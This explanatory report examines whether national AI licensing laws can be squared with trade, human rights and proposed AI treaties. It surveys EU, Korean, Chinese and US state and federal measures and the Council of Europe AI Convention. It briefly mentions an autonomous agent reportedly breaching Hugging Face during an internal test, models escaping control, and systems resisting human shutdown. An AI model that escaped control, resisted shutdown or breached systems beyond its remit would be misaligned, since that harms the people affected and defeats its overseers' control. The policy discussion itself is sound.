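# Can national AI safety regimes be made compatible with international treaties?

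## What does it mean for a national AI licence to be compatible with a treaty?

An AI licence is permission that a developer must get from a public authority before training, releasing or exporting a powerful AI model. A treaty is a binding written agreement between states. Existing treaties on trade, investment and human rights limit what a licensing law may contain. Diplomats and researchers have also proposed new treaties that would oblige countries to test, license or restrict frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

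Interest in such treaties grew during 2026. On 21 September Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched a statement that 22 political leaders endorsed. It calls for mandatory testing before deployment and for a United Nations institution that could set standards and enable verification, in which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, according to the Hindustan Times article *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The statement is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France have not signed it.

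### What a licence is

Nuclear law has the most settled vocabulary for licensing because it has been used to license dangerous technology for decades. *Handbook on Nuclear Law* (Stoiber, Cherf and colleagues, 2010) offers model clauses for countries drafting a nuclear statute. Its licensing clause prohibits anyone from carrying out a given activity unless the regulator has specifically authorised it or has exempted it.

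The invented country of Ruritania will serve as an example from here on. Ruritanian law makes it an offence to release any AI model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations without a permit from the national AI office. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of that threshold. Governments use computing power as a stand-in for dangerous abilities. This is less exact than regulating those abilities directly, but a developer can work out the computing power in advance, whereas governments often learn of an ability only after training or even after release.

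Ruritania could have chosen something milder than a licence. Under a duty to disclose, the developer must send its plans or test results to the AI office, but can then go ahead with the release. Under a duty to be audited, the developer must also let an outside examiner look at the model or the records, but need not wait for the examiner's verdict before release. Under an emergency power, every model is lawful until an official orders it off the market. An export control is a national rule that requires permission to send goods, software or technology abroad, or to give foreign nationals access to them. It need not restrict release at home.

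If the authority does nothing, a model stays unreleased under a licence but is released under a disclosure duty, an audit duty or an emergency power. Delay therefore disadvantages the developer under a licence and the public under the other measures, which explains much of the dispute over licensing. This also matters for treaties, because failing to grant a permit can keep a foreign product out of a market as effectively as banning it.

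Real measures blur these distinctions. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of them, after concern about a reported way round their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days (Biometric Update, *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, 2026). The directive was worded like an export control but had the effect of an emergency stop. It was not a licence to release, because the models were already in use. The same article describes a proposal by the legal scholar Federico Fusco for confidential notice to a regulator, a risk assessment and restricted access for some dangerous capabilities. He explicitly does not want licensing. Fusco and the supporters of licensing agree that releasing a capable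 enough model changes the threat before anyone commits an offence, but they disagree over who should have to act first.

A full licensing regime usually includes the milder tools too. Stoiber and colleagues combine licensing with notification, inspection and penalties, recommend notification alone for some low-hazard sources, and would let an inspector suspend an activity immediately if danger is imminent. Ruritania's statute would probably be similar, with disclosure in the application form, an audit in the testing requirement and a power to suspend the permit afterwards. One of these parts can breach a treaty even if the others comply with it.

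### How a treaty binds

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) is a treaty that sets out the rules for making and keeping treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title, so a "protocol" or an "accord" may be one. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a guide for trade officials, describes the convention as codifying customary law. Customary rules also bind states that never joined the convention.

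Negotiators first adopt a text. All the states drafting it must agree, or, at an international conference, two thirds of those present and voting, unless the same majority picks another rule. Representatives then sign. Signature can bind a state immediately if the treaty says so, but for important treaties, states normally agree to be bound by ratifying after they sign. Even then, the treaty may not take effect for years, because it enters into force only when the conditions its drafters set are met. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) required ratification by 22 states, including 17 with a reactor that had run. An AI treaty could similarly require ratification by the countries where frontier developers are based. Such a clause would keep the treaty from entering into force without those countries, but it would also let a few governments block its entry into force.

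Signing a treaty without ratifying it has a modest legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Suppose Ruritania signs an AI treaty that requires permits for large training runs. It need not pass a permit law yet, but it would find it harder to defend sponsoring a huge run without oversight, timed to finish before the treaty takes effect. Where the line falls between those two cases is debatable.

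Once the treaty is in force, Article 26 requires the parties to perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party may not invoke its domestic law to justify a failure to perform. Otherwise, any parliament could release its country from a treaty by passing a statute. A separate article covers domestic rules on who has the power to conclude a treaty.

Iran tested this in summer 2025, when it enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA after Israeli and American attacks on its nuclear sites. The law made any future inspection depend on the approval of the Supreme National Security Council, as Deccan Herald's *Iran enacts law suspending cooperation with UN nuclear watchdog IAEA* reported. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that September that national law can create obligations at home but none for the agency, and that Iran's inspection agreement remained in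 force (IAEA, 2025). The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) took the same position the following June. Article 27 supports their legal position and settles who is in breach, but it has done less to secure access for inspectors. In November 2026 inspectors could reach only one Iranian plant, at Bushehr, as Outlook India's *Iran Reaffirms NPT Commitment As Hardliners Push For Nuclear Bomb* reported. Tehran maintained that it had not suspended its treaty commitments and that the attacks had made normal cooperation impossible.

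Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so an AI treaty without China or the United States would not bind them. Article 30 covers conflicts between treaties. The later treaty prevails if every party to the earlier one has joined it. Otherwise, the earlier treaty still governs relations with those that have not joined. Suppose Ruritania has a trade agreement with Freedonia, then joins an AI treaty that bans imports of models from countries without licensing. If Freedonia has not joined the AI treaty, it can still hold Ruritania to the trade agreement, regardless of the AI treaty's terms. To comply with both, Ruritania would need an exception in the trade agreement itself.

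These obligations are between states, and whether a company or court inside Ruritania must follow the treaty depends on Ruritania's constitution. In some countries a treaty becomes part of domestic law automatically, through a constitutional or legislative provision, and officials and courts can apply its text directly. In others the legislature must first turn the treaty into domestic rules. The main reason for the difference is the division of power between government and parliament. Where ministers can ratify a treaty without a parliamentary vote, automatic effect would let them make law alone, so the constitution requires a statute. Where parliament has already approved the treaty, the worry is smaller. Even countries where treaties become law automatically often apply one directly only if it is "self-executing", meaning that courts can enforce it without further legislation, and Stoiber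 and colleagues warn that states use the idea in very different ways. A duty to license AI models would seldom qualify, because domestic rules would still have to specify who the regulator is, what an applicant must show and what the penalty is.

### Three meanings of "compatible"

A national licence can be compatible with international treaties in three senses, and Ruritania's permit can be compatible in one sense but not in another.

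In one sense, a national AI licence is compatible if it breaches no existing treaty. If Ruritania's AI office decides domestic applications in six weeks but leaves foreign ones for a year, trading partners can complain that it breaches national treatment, the trade rule that a country must treat foreign goods, services or suppliers no worse than domestic ones. A researcher barred from publishing a model might complain under a human rights treaty. Ruritania can often fix such faults by redrafting the licensing rules, without giving up the licence.

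A national licence can be compatible with an AI treaty in the sense that it carries out what the treaty requires. Suppose a treaty obliges every party to approve training runs above 10^26 operations before they begin, but Ruritania's law requires a permit only for release. A company there could train a model far above the threshold and use it internally for years without a permit. Even if the law complied with every trade agreement, Ruritania would be in breach of the AI treaty from the day its obligations took effect. It could not excuse the breach on the grounds that its parliament had legislated only for release.

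*The licence works alongside other countries' licences.* Freedonia also requires a permit above 10^26 operations, but it counts the computing used to refine a model after its main training, and it rejects test results from laboratories it has not accredited. The same model may then need a permit in one country but not the other, and a developer that needs both must pay for two rounds of tests, even though neither country has broken a treaty. Belfield expects companies themselves to press for common standards, since they will not want to supply slightly different information a dozen times. Differences between licences can also reduce safety. If Ruritania permits a model that Freedonia has refused, and the developer puts the model's files online, people in Freedonia can download it anyway.

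The first two meanings are in tension. The provisions an AI treaty is most likely to demand, such as inspections of foreign firms or a ban on supplying countries outside the treaty, are also the most open to challenge under older agreements. It is easy to write a weak licence that complies with those agreements, but hard to write one that is also strong enough to carry out a serious AI treaty.

### The nuclear model

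Many AI proposals copy civil nuclear law, which has combined national licences with international supervision for decades. It does so through two separate arrangements.

The IAEA's nuclear safety convention covers the safety of nuclear power plants. Each party must maintain a licensing system, forbid anyone to run a plant without a licence, and keep its regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. The licence holder has prime responsibility for safety. International oversight is light. Every party reports on what it has done, and the others review the reports at meetings no more than three years apart, where the debates are confidential. Only the national regulator issues licences, and the convention gives foreign inspectors no right of entry.

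The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The IAEA uses these checks to verify that a state is not using its nuclear programme to make weapons. The safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful use in those countries, whereas the nuclear-weapon states have only voluntary agreements, according to the IAEA's summary of the legal framework. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

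A treaty binds states, so a reactor operator has no duties to the IAEA until a domestic statute creates them. The model clauses of Stoiber and colleagues require anyone licensed to handle nuclear material to keep records, take physical inventories, give notice of imports and exports, and let IAEA inspectors in. The national authority collects the information and passes it to the IAEA. The state's treaty obligation thus becomes a duty of the licensee, which can lose its licence for breaching it.

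Belfield's plan applies nearly every part of this system to AI. National regulators would first require developers to notify them of large training runs, later to get approval before starting them, and finally to get approval before releasing a model. An international agency would set standards and monitor compliance. The non-proliferation treaty forbids supplying nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards, and Belfield similarly proposes that only countries with a certified regime could import advanced chips. IAEA safeguards check whether nuclear material is being diverted to weapons, though in places Belfield writes as if they checked the safety of power plants. A treaty that sent inspectors to find out whether AI models are safe would therefore go further than nuclear law does for reactors.

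According to Belfield, critics of the nuclear comparison object that states do not agree on the danger of AI as they did on that of nuclear weapons in 1957, that the IAEA has failed, and that software, unlike uranium, is intangible. He answers that testing will supply evidence about the danger, that most assessments of the agency are favourable, and that training a frontier model takes enormous, visible and expensive equipment, which an inspector can find. He concedes that the case weakens if cheaper methods, or training spread over many sites, make the equipment harder to spot. His answer about equipment also applies only to training. Anyone who has a finished model's files can copy them, so the nuclear precedent suits a permit to train much better than it suits Ruritania's permit to release.

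## Which national AI laws come closest to licensing?

No country yet requires developers to get a permit before they train a frontier model. Of the laws in force in early December 2026, China's filing rules come closest to licensing, but they apply only to services offered to the public. The European Union, South Korea and three American states mostly require risk assessment and disclosure. The United States has no binding federal law on frontier models, although members of Congress have proposed measures ranging from annual audits to a permanent ban on the most powerful systems.

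The names of these measures are a poor guide to how they work. A "filing" can operate as a permit, while a compulsory "registration" may give officials no power to refuse. A better test is whether a company may proceed if the authority does not respond.

### Europe, South Korea and China

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws up to June 2026 by the Washington research institute CSIS, providers of models trained with more than 10^23 operations must maintain technical documentation and a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk when training exceeds 10^25 operations. A provider can try to rebut the presumption,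 and the European AI Office, which supervises these models, can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold or will meet it, but need not wait for a reply before release. Companies may sign a Code of Practice that details how to comply. Signatories promise outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they cannot find qualified evaluators. According to CSIS, companies objected that this went beyond the Act, while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that they should not "grade their own homework".

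The duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. European law requires disclosure and lets officials intervene, but a model stays on the market unless they do.

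South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is milder. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must identify and reduce risks over the model's life and send the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which by itself would barely deter a company that spends billions on training. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

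China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer services to the Chinese public. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, officials examine the model and companies wait for acceptance before they launch, so a product stays off the market if the regulator doesn't respond, as it would under Ruritania's permit.

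The Chinese rules nevertheless differ from most proposals for frontier licensing. They apply to developers that offer AI services to the public in mainland China, regardless of how much compute was used in training. Like Ruritania's permit, they therefore do not cover training or purely internal use. Much of the assessment also concerns forbidden political content.

### The American states

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the largest developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, defined mainly as those with annual revenue above $500 million. Both laws require these developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they will assess and reduce severe risks, and to report serious incidents. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, but only 24 hours in either state when there is an imminent threat to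 life. Each developer sets its own risk limits. State officials can take action against a developer that does not publish its framework or does not follow it, but they do not approve models.

Illinois's SB 315, now law, adds a compulsory independent audit. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, lists Illinois with California and New York among the states that have enacted frontier-AI legislation. *United States*, a guide by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, gives the starting dates as January 2026 for California's law, January 2027 for New York's, and 2028 for the annual audits in Illinois.

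CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations and about fifteen with between 10^25 and 10^26. The European threshold of 10^25 therefore covered about six times as many models as the American threshold of 10^26, even before the states applied their revenue tests. These counts depend on outside estimates of training compute, and developers have released many models since.

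A stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and placed duties on computing providers and auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Legislators later removed compulsory outside evaluation from SB 53 and RAISE before those bills became law. CSIS concludes that the heaviest proposals have failed while those close to existing industry practice have passed. This is good evidence of what a state legislature can enact under pressure from industry, but much weaker evidence about whether the lighter rules are enough, since most are too new to have faced a serious test.

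### Voluntary federal arrangements

The Trump administration briefly considered something closer to licensing. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then spoke of an order requiring models with major security implications to be proven safe before release.

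Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June, was much weaker. It lets a company choose whether to give the government access to a model before release, for a review of up to 30 days. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, has evaluation agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

The White House Accord of 29 September is also voluntary. Its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and it relies mainly on measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). It leaves room for later regulation. President Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

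Refusing a voluntary review may still hurt a company, because the same government has other powers over it, as the June export directive against two Claude models showed. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the White House's use of its evaluation framework has shown how arbitrary such discretion can be. Cato therefore wants narrower federal powers. Supporters of licensing could instead ask for a statute that sets the tests, deadlines and appeals in advance.

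### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have written the most detailed of the federal bills, the FRONTIER Act. Its frontier-model rules grew out of their broader June draft, the Great American AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. They introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees that day, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

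In its introduced form, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. It divides their developers into three tiers:

- Every *frontier developer* must publish a report on a new model before or at release, and must report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
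- A *large* frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must also publish and follow a risk framework, pay for an independent compliance audit every year and report on risks from its internal use of models.
- A *very large* frontier developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

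Suppose a company has earned $200 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI. Its auditor must check whether the company followed its own framework. An outside body would also have to judge whether the framework was good enough, but only if the company grew into the top tier.

Precautions are judged acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. Two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model because one expected larger medical or economic benefits.

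Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license verification organisations, rather than developers, after checking the organisations' methods and independence from the industry. These organisations would report at least every six months, and the developer would have 14 days to respond to their recommendations. The Under Secretary could revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the organisation had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Developers would face fines for refusing access or failing to respond. The bill sets no separate fine for not carrying out a recommendation, although later regulations could require corrective action in some cases.

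One clause resembles a licence for developers. A large frontier developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The Under Secretary has no stated power to reject an accurate statement, so the clause creates a register rather than a licence. A future licensing authority could still use the register to identify the companies it needs to regulate.

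Under the bill, the government can stop a model mainly through emergency orders. If the Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", a provisional order can suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. It can request a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order then lasts up to 90 days, so the government can stop a model for at most 135 days before it must make a fresh finding to renew the order. This differs from licensing because the government must keep justifying the suspension, rather than the developer having to justify release.

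Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can lead to ten years in prison. The orders also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

"Imminent" may cover more than it seems to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending *risk*, and a catastrophic risk needs only to be foreseeable and material. Under a literal reading, a model could qualify because the risk already exists, even if no disaster is close. A court might read the word more narrowly. Cato argues that the government should have to defend any shutdown before a judge, but under the bill, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. If the government suspended a company's model for 45 days and then let the order lapse, the company might never get ordinary judicial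 review.

The bill also makes these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This covers "conditioning" development as well as suspending it, so an official could not use an older statute to create a permit system on that ground. A later act of Congress, including one implementing a treaty, could create such a system if it referred expressly to this section. Officials could still act on other grounds, which leaves room for dispute about their real reasons.

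The Under Secretary could raise the computing and financial thresholds but never lower them, even though the bill also required thresholds that capture the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. If a more efficient method produced a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, the European AI Office could designate it, whereas the Under Secretary would have to wait for Congress. Newsom similarly argued, when he vetoed SB 1047, that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the largest ones.

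Under the last major provision, federal law would preempt, or displace, some state laws. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The ban also covers any state requirement related to catastrophic risk that a model be certified, registered or otherwise approved before it is developed or released. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. As introduced, the bill would prevent California from creating a frontier licence, and it would not create a federal one.

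### Proposals that require permission

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) is far more restrictive. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). Sanders had already proposed halting data centre construction until Congress legislated on AI, in S. 4214. The Senate referred that bill to committee in March (U.S. Senate, 2026).

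The bill summarized in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that can easily be modified to do so. It would also ban systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

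Only the second part resembles licensing, because it would pause advanced models other than superintelligence until the agency was ready to review them. No applicant could get permission for superintelligence. Much would depend on the definition. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives different criteria from the sponsors' summary, including the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. Some of these abilities are much easier to test than "human cognitive performance", but they would also create disputes over whether more of today's models meet the definition.

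Representative Pramila Jayapal has separately proposed federal charters for AI companies, an idea borrowed from bank regulation. She released a framework for a National AI Charter Act on 1 October but had not turned it into a bill by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would charter the smaller ones. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years.

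Jayapal's plan also requires permission for individual products. Developers would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release. Federal inspectors could later trigger a shutdown. A company with a valid charter could therefore still fail to get a particular model approved. The framework goes well beyond safety. It would require union representation on boards and ban owning both AI systems and AI infrastructure. It does not define "AI company". Because each large developer would need a vote of Congress, permission would also depend heavily on politics, however good the developer's safety evidence was.

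Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a proposal on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he would require a risk assessment before training or internal use, and independent testing with a government power to block unsafe models. He also suggests that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. The power to block is not quite licensing if models may go ahead unless officials block them. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but Casar replied that systems too powerful for humans to control must be banned.

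The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep a working means of shutdown and would let the Department of Homeland Security order its use after certain incidents, but it would not require approval before release. The sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing. The bill might therefore miss the kind of accident that prompted it, though the FRONTIER Act would cover internal use.

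| Measure and status | Trigger | Main duty | Authority | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | 10^25 operations or designation | Disclosure and risk control | European AI Office | Fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of model |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force | 10^26 operations | Risk control and disclosure | Science ministry | Fine up to 30 million won |
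| China's generative AI measures, in force | Public service able to influence opinion | Filing that works as permission | Cyberspace Administration | Correction or suspension of service |
| California, New York and Illinois laws, enacted | Mainly 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Disclosure; audit in Illinois from 2028 | State authorities | Fines, up to $1 million a violation in California |
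| Executive Order 14409, in effect | Company volunteers | Nothing binding; review of up to 30 days | Federal government | None |
| White House Accord, signed | Company signs | Nothing binding; safety audits | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act, bill | 10^26 operations, then revenue and spending | Disclosure, audit and emergency stop | Commerce Department | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day and prison for defying orders |
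| AI Kill Switch Act, bill | $100 million training cost and $500 million revenue | Shutdown capability and incident reports | Homeland Security | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million for defying orders |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, bill | Superintelligence or advanced development | Ban; pause until review exists | New federal agency | Corporate death penalty; up to 20 years in prison |
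| National AI Charter Act, framework only | Being an AI company; high-risk system | Permission for company and for product | Congress and new charter authority | Civil penalties; shutdown or separation orders |

### Congress after the midterm elections

Congress had enacted none of these federal proposals by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill on federal permits and electricity costs for data centres, but that bill does not license models. Lieu wants his kill-switch bill passed before this Congress ends in early January, when all unfinished bills lapse.

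Democrats won both houses in the November elections, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte. An outline she released on 19 November would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement, Lau and colleagues report. Trahan had not published the new bill text by the end of November.

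Other members of Congress are preparing their own versions. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announced another outline, also on 19 November. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would block self-improving models until federal safeguards exist, and Senator Mark Warner has proposed testing and verification led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to Crowell & Moring.

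A Democratic majority cannot pass a strict licensing requirement over President Trump's veto without Republican votes, because an override takes two thirds of both houses. If every member voted and every Democrat agreed, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The Cato Institute expects the threat of a veto to keep heavy regulation from becoming law. Audit and incident-reporting requirements have a better chance because they already have sponsors from both parties. State legislatures may act sooner than Congress. Democrats took full control of six more states in November, and Trahan's new outline would let those states go further than federal law.

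## What do existing AI agreements require of national law?

The main treaty on artificial intelligence is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature on 5 September. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. The Convention is not yet in force. Once it is, parties will have to manage the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they will not have to license frontier models. The other international agreements on AI safety, such as the G7's Hiroshima Process code and the Paris Call of November 2026, are not binding.

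Eleven states outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, Japan and Canada, helped negotiate the Convention. The Council of Europe (2024) published an explanatory report that comments on each article. The report is good evidence of what the drafters meant, but it is not an authoritative interpretation.

### What the Convention covers

The Convention defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. It sets no threshold of training compute. It applies to activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so it covers a small program that ranks applicants for welfare payments as well as a frontier model.

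Each party must apply the Convention to AI used by public authorities or by companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it can either apply the Convention's main principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it later. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces three of these declarations. Norway will apply the Convention's obligations to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures.

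Under the second option, according to the explanatory report, a government need not pass new legislation and may rely on administrative or even voluntary measures. If the United States ratified, it could cite the White House Accord, in which AI companies promise safety audits, as part of its compliance. It would still have to act on the risks, because the report says that acknowledging them is not enough.

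The Convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, whether an agency or a contractor carries them out. Other international law, including human rights law, still applies to those activities. If the same model serves both an intelligence agency and a tax office, only the intelligence work is exempt.

For frontier models, the exclusion for research and development probably matters more. The Convention does not apply to research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Suppose a Ruritanian company trains a model with 10^26 operations and lets only its own engineers use it, to write code for the next model. The company could say that this is still research. Ruritania's AI office could reply that a tool hundreds of employees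 use every day is available for use. The Convention does not define the phrase, so either reading is arguable. Under the explanatory report, a released model should in principle comply with the Convention, including in its design and development. That gives the company a reason to take care during training, but nobody has to check the training run beforehand.

### Risk management, testing and bans

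Article 16 comes closest to addressing licensing. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. The measures must take account of how severe and probable the harm is, apply throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. "Where appropriate", they must also require testing before a system is first made available and again when it changes significantly. The explanatory report suggests that testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of the system.

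Article 16 does not specify who should judge the results or require anyone to approve a model before release. A company could test its own model, file the results and release the model on the same day. The Convention has no counterpart to the licensing clause in the IAEA's nuclear safety convention. It does require an independent and impartial oversight mechanism with enough powers, expertise and resources, but this can be an existing body such as a data protection authority.

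Article 16 also obliges each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures on certain uses of AI that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that considers a ban in good faith and rejects it has complied. The explanatory report advises governments to consider bans only for unacceptable risks, to look first for ways to reduce the risk, and to review any ban so that they can lift it. The clause concerns uses of AI, such as a kind of surveillance, whereas the ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar propose would forbid development. A party could adopt their ban, but the Convention does not require it to consider one.

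### Would a licensing law be enough?

Licensing is stricter than anything in the Convention, and Ruritania's permit would probably satisfy the duty to require testing for the models it covers. But Ruritania would still be a long way from full compliance. Its permit applies only above 10^26 operations, so it would miss the welfare program and nearly every other system that police forces, courts and employers use. If the AI office checks only whether models help with weapons and cyberattacks, it will also miss discrimination and invasions of privacy. The Convention also requires a way for people to complain when an AI system has violated their rights, and a release permit does not provide one. Ruritania might already have equality and data protection laws that fill these gaps. Those laws would count, because the Convention allows parties to "adopt or maintain" measures.

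A badly designed permit system could breach the Convention. Parties must seek to protect people's ability to form opinions freely, and must keep AI activities consistent with their human rights obligations. If Ruritania's AI office refused permits to models that criticised the government, those refusals would be hard to reconcile with either duty. A party that copied the parts of China's pre-launch assessment that deal with forbidden political content would risk breaching the Convention.

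Because of its research exclusion, the Convention does not require Ruritania to make developers get a permit for training. Ruritania may still require a permit for training as well as release, because Article 22 preserves a party's freedom to grant "a wider measure of protection" than the Convention does.

Article 22 removes objections only under the Convention itself. Article 27 allows parties that already have an agreement on the same matters to keep applying it between themselves, as long as they respect the Convention's object and purpose, and the explanatory report counts trade agreements among these. If Freedonia complained that Ruritania's licensing requirement breached their trade agreement, Ruritania could not answer that the Convention obliged it to license models, because it could have complied without doing so. Because the Convention requires little, it avoids clashing with older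 treaties but offers little defence for a strict national law.

### Special rules for the EU and for federations

Parties that belong to the EU must apply EU rules in their dealings with each other. If France and Germany both joined, the AI Act would govern a question between them about a frontier model, while the Convention would apply in full between either of them and Japan. The same rule covers countries outside the EU, such as Norway, to the extent that EU rules bind them. The Convention will probably change little about how Europe treats frontier models, because the EU has declared that it will apply the Convention's obligations to companies through the AI Act, which is already law.

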